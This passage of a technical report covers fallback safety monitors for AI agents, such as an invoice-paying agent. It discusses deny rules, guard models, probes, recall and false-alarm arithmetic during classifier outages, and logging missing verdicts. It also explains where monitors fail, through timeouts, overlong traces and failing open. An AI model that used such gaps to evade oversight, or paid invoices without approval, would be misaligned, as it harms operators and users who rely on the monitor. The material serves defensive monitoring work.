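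Rules are the most dependable option because they need no model. Claude Code's deny rules, for example, block the listed actions in every permission mode. Anthropic recommends them over an instruction such as "don't push". The classifier rereads that instruction from the conversation at each check, so it can lose the instruction when the software shortens a long conversation. For the invoice agent, a rule that blocks payments without an approval on record would be a good fallback. A broad list of alarming phrases would be a poor one, because Felicia and colleagues' text patterns flagged 78% of safe traces.

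A smaller guard is the simplest replacement. Mozilla.ai's wrapper supports both the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3, but both are gated, so an access problem could affect both. The 1B version probably also shares the 8B version's weakness on unsafe tool use, since Meta built both for chat. Khatri and colleagues cite an effort to shrink a guard from 7 billion to 67 million parameters, which made it fast enough but somewhat reduced safety.

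Claude Code uses general-purpose models as fallbacks. If the server doesn't review a session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. If the user's provider doesn't offer that model, Claude Code uses the model that is running the session, or an Opus model if the session runs on one of the Fable models. In most of these cases, the agent's own model judges the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input, so the classifier doesn't see the agent's justifications. But a model that misread "review this invoice" as permission to pay when it was the agent might misread it the same way when it is the classifier.

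A probe on the agent's own model avoids most delays. Khatri and colleagues compare the time taken by two separate filters, one for the prompt and one for the response, with the time taken by a probe:

L_guard = T_prompt + T_model + T_response + 2T_network,

L_probe = max(T_model, T_probe).

The guard's delays add up because each stage waits for the one before it. The probe runs alongside the model on the same machine, so the total delay depends only on the slower of the two. If each filter took 200 milliseconds, the model 500 and each network trip 50, the guarded system would take one second and the system with the probe half a second. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, the probe took under 1 millisecond. It also has fewer ways to fail because it needs no network trip or second host.

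However, they tested their probes on chat data, and Jiao and Anderson's linear probe did much worse on agent-trace datasets it had not been trained on. An operator should therefore train a fallback probe on the agent's own traces before an outage. Training the probe on the main classifier's past verdicts would avoid the need for new labels, but the probe would learn to repeat that classifier's misses.

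Published measurements of how well a fallback works during an outage are hard to find. The closest is probably Anthropic's comparison of auto mode's fast first check with the full two-stage system on the same actions. The first check alone missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked far more ordinary ones, so a simpler detector doesn't necessarily have lower recall. However, both stages belong to one system and need the same host, so an outage there would disable both.

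### Recall during an outage

Let q be the share of unsafe traces for which the main detector gives no verdict. Let r_m be its recall on the remaining unsafe traces, and r_f the fallback's recall on the traces it has to judge. Total recall is

R = (1 − q)r_m + q·r_f.

As an invented example, suppose r_m is 0.80, r_f is 0.50, and 2% of unsafe traces occur during an outage. Total recall is then 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.794. Failing open would give 0.784, so the fallback adds only 0.01 to recall.

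If 30% of unsafe traces are long enough to time out, the classifier catches 80% of the others, and the fallback probe catches 50% of the long ones, total recall is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71. Without the fallback, a system that fails open would catch only 56%. Its uptime might still look good, because uptime is measured over all requests and unsafe traces may be a small share of them.

False alarms on safe traces also affect the choice. Suppose that 10% of safe traces also get no verdict, and that specificity is 0.98 for the main detector and 0.90 for the fallback.

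| When there is no verdict | Unsafe traces stopped | Safe traces stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 56% | 1.8% |
| Use the fallback | 71% | 2.8% |
| Fail closed | 86% | 11.8% |

In this example, the fallback catches half of the unsafe traces that failing open would miss and stops only one more safe trace in a hundred. Failing closed stops the most harm but interrupts about one safe trace in eight. That might be justified for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that drafts meeting notes.

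The fallback's recall has to be measured on the kind of trace it will receive. A detector that catches 50% of all unsafe traces might catch only 20% of very long ones, and total recall would then be 62% instead of 71%.

### A silent switch changes the flag rate

If an outage interrupts the scoring of stored traces, the best fallback may be to rerun the same classifier an hour later, since measurement, unlike blocking, often doesn't need an immediate answer. Waiting doesn't help when traces are too long for the classifier or nobody can download its weights, so an evaluator may still have to use a second detector for part of the data.

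Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 traces are unsafe. The main detector has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and the fallback has a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.90.

| | Main detector | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe traces flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Safe traces flagged | 19 | 95 |
| Flag rate | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| Precision | 68% | 21% |

An operator who didn't know about the switch would see the flag rate double and might conclude that the agent had become twice as harmful, even though the harm rate stayed at 5%. After the switch, the detector would also catch 15 fewer unsafe traces. Real detectors can differ by much more. By Anthropic's figures, auto mode's flag rate on ordinary tool calls would rise from 0.4% to 8.5% if its first check had to work without the second.

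An evaluator can correct the flag rate for recall and specificity only if they know which detector produced the flags. Using each detector's own figures gives a corrected rate of 5% in both columns. Applying the main detector's figures to the fallback's flags would give 12.8%.

Every verdict therefore has to carry the name and version of the detector that gave it. A record for a long trace might look like this:

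```json
{"trace": "run-0412",
 "main_detector": "guard-8b v3",
 "main_result": "no verdict: timeout",
 "fallback": "payment-rules v7",
 "fallback_result": "safe"}
```

A trace with no verdict should never count as "safe". In the outage with long traces, the main detector would return no verdict for 15 of the 50 unsafe traces and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Counting all 110 as safe would cut the flag rate from 5.9% to 4.5%, making the agent look safer when only the monitoring had failed. Excluding them would also understate the risk, because only 35 of the remaining 890 traces (3.9%) are unsafe, compared with 50 of the full 1,000 (5%).

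Even if those 890 traces were all labelled correctly, the overall unsafe rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 14.5%, depending on how many of the 110 unjudged traces were unsafe. Reading a random sample of the 110 by hand would narrow that range.

Snowflake's detector reports model errors, malformed output and inconsistent fields (for example, a "safe" label next to the code of a violated category) as failures instead of converting them into harmless verdicts. Work that can be retried stays in a queue, and anything that still fails becomes an exception. A run ends only when the system has dealt with all active and postponed work, so difficult sessions can't be left out of a summary unnoticed. Snowflake also keeps the prompts, model routes and policy settings fixed during each run, so the detector can't change partway through without a record.

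Some other products also record missing verdicts separately. The library described in Mend's *Error handling* lets a request continue by default when a guard fails to run, but marks it "execution_failed" and doesn't count the error as a safety violation. LangWatch marks requests that it lets through unchecked. By contrast, API7's gateway runs no guards on uploaded or downloaded files and doesn't record that it skipped the check, so an empty field in its log could mean that a guard found nothing or that no guard ran.

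Counting a missing verdict as "unsafe" is also a mistake. Before version 2.1.225, if a safety filter refused the classifier's request, Claude Code gave the agent the same message as a real block and counted the refusal towards the limit at which auto mode pauses. An evaluator who used those denials to measure harm would have counted some actions as harmful that no classifier had judged. Current versions tell the agent that the denial isn't a judgement about its action.

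### Testing the fallback

An operator can measure the fallback's recall and specificity while the main detector is still working by running both on the same labelled traces. Only the main detector decides what the agent may do, so the fallback's errors don't affect users. The traces need to include many unsafe ones, because a fallback that catches 10 of 20 could have a true recall from about 30% to 70%, while one that catches 50 of 100 is probably between 40% and 60%.

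The same test shows how much the two detectors' misses overlap. Suppose the main detector catches 80 of 100 unsafe traces and the fallback catches 50, including 45 that the main detector also catches. The fallback then catches 5 of the 20 that the main detector misses. That may justify running it all the time, if its false alarms are tolerable.

The fallback needs a separate test on traces that the main detector can't process. People have to label a sample of these traces, because the main detector gives no verdicts to compare against and the fallback's own verdicts can't show whether it is right. If long traces cause most of the missing verdicts, the sample should consist of long traces.

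To test the fallback, the operator also has to switch off the main classifier, preferably in a copy of the system where the agent can't spend real money. Each cause of failure needs its own test, since a product like Fiddler's responds differently to an unreachable service than to a failed check. The operator can disconnect the classifier's host, delay its answer past the time limit, revoke its credentials, submit a trace that is too long, and return an empty string instead of a verdict. Changing one setting in Claude Code makes it skip the server's review and send its own classifier requests. A debug log names the model that receives them.

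In each trial, a planted unsafe payment should end in a block or a fallback verdict, and the record should name the cause and the detector. The operator should then restore the main detector and check that it takes over. A system that stays on its fallback after the outage would keep working, but with lower recall and more false alarms, and users might not notice.
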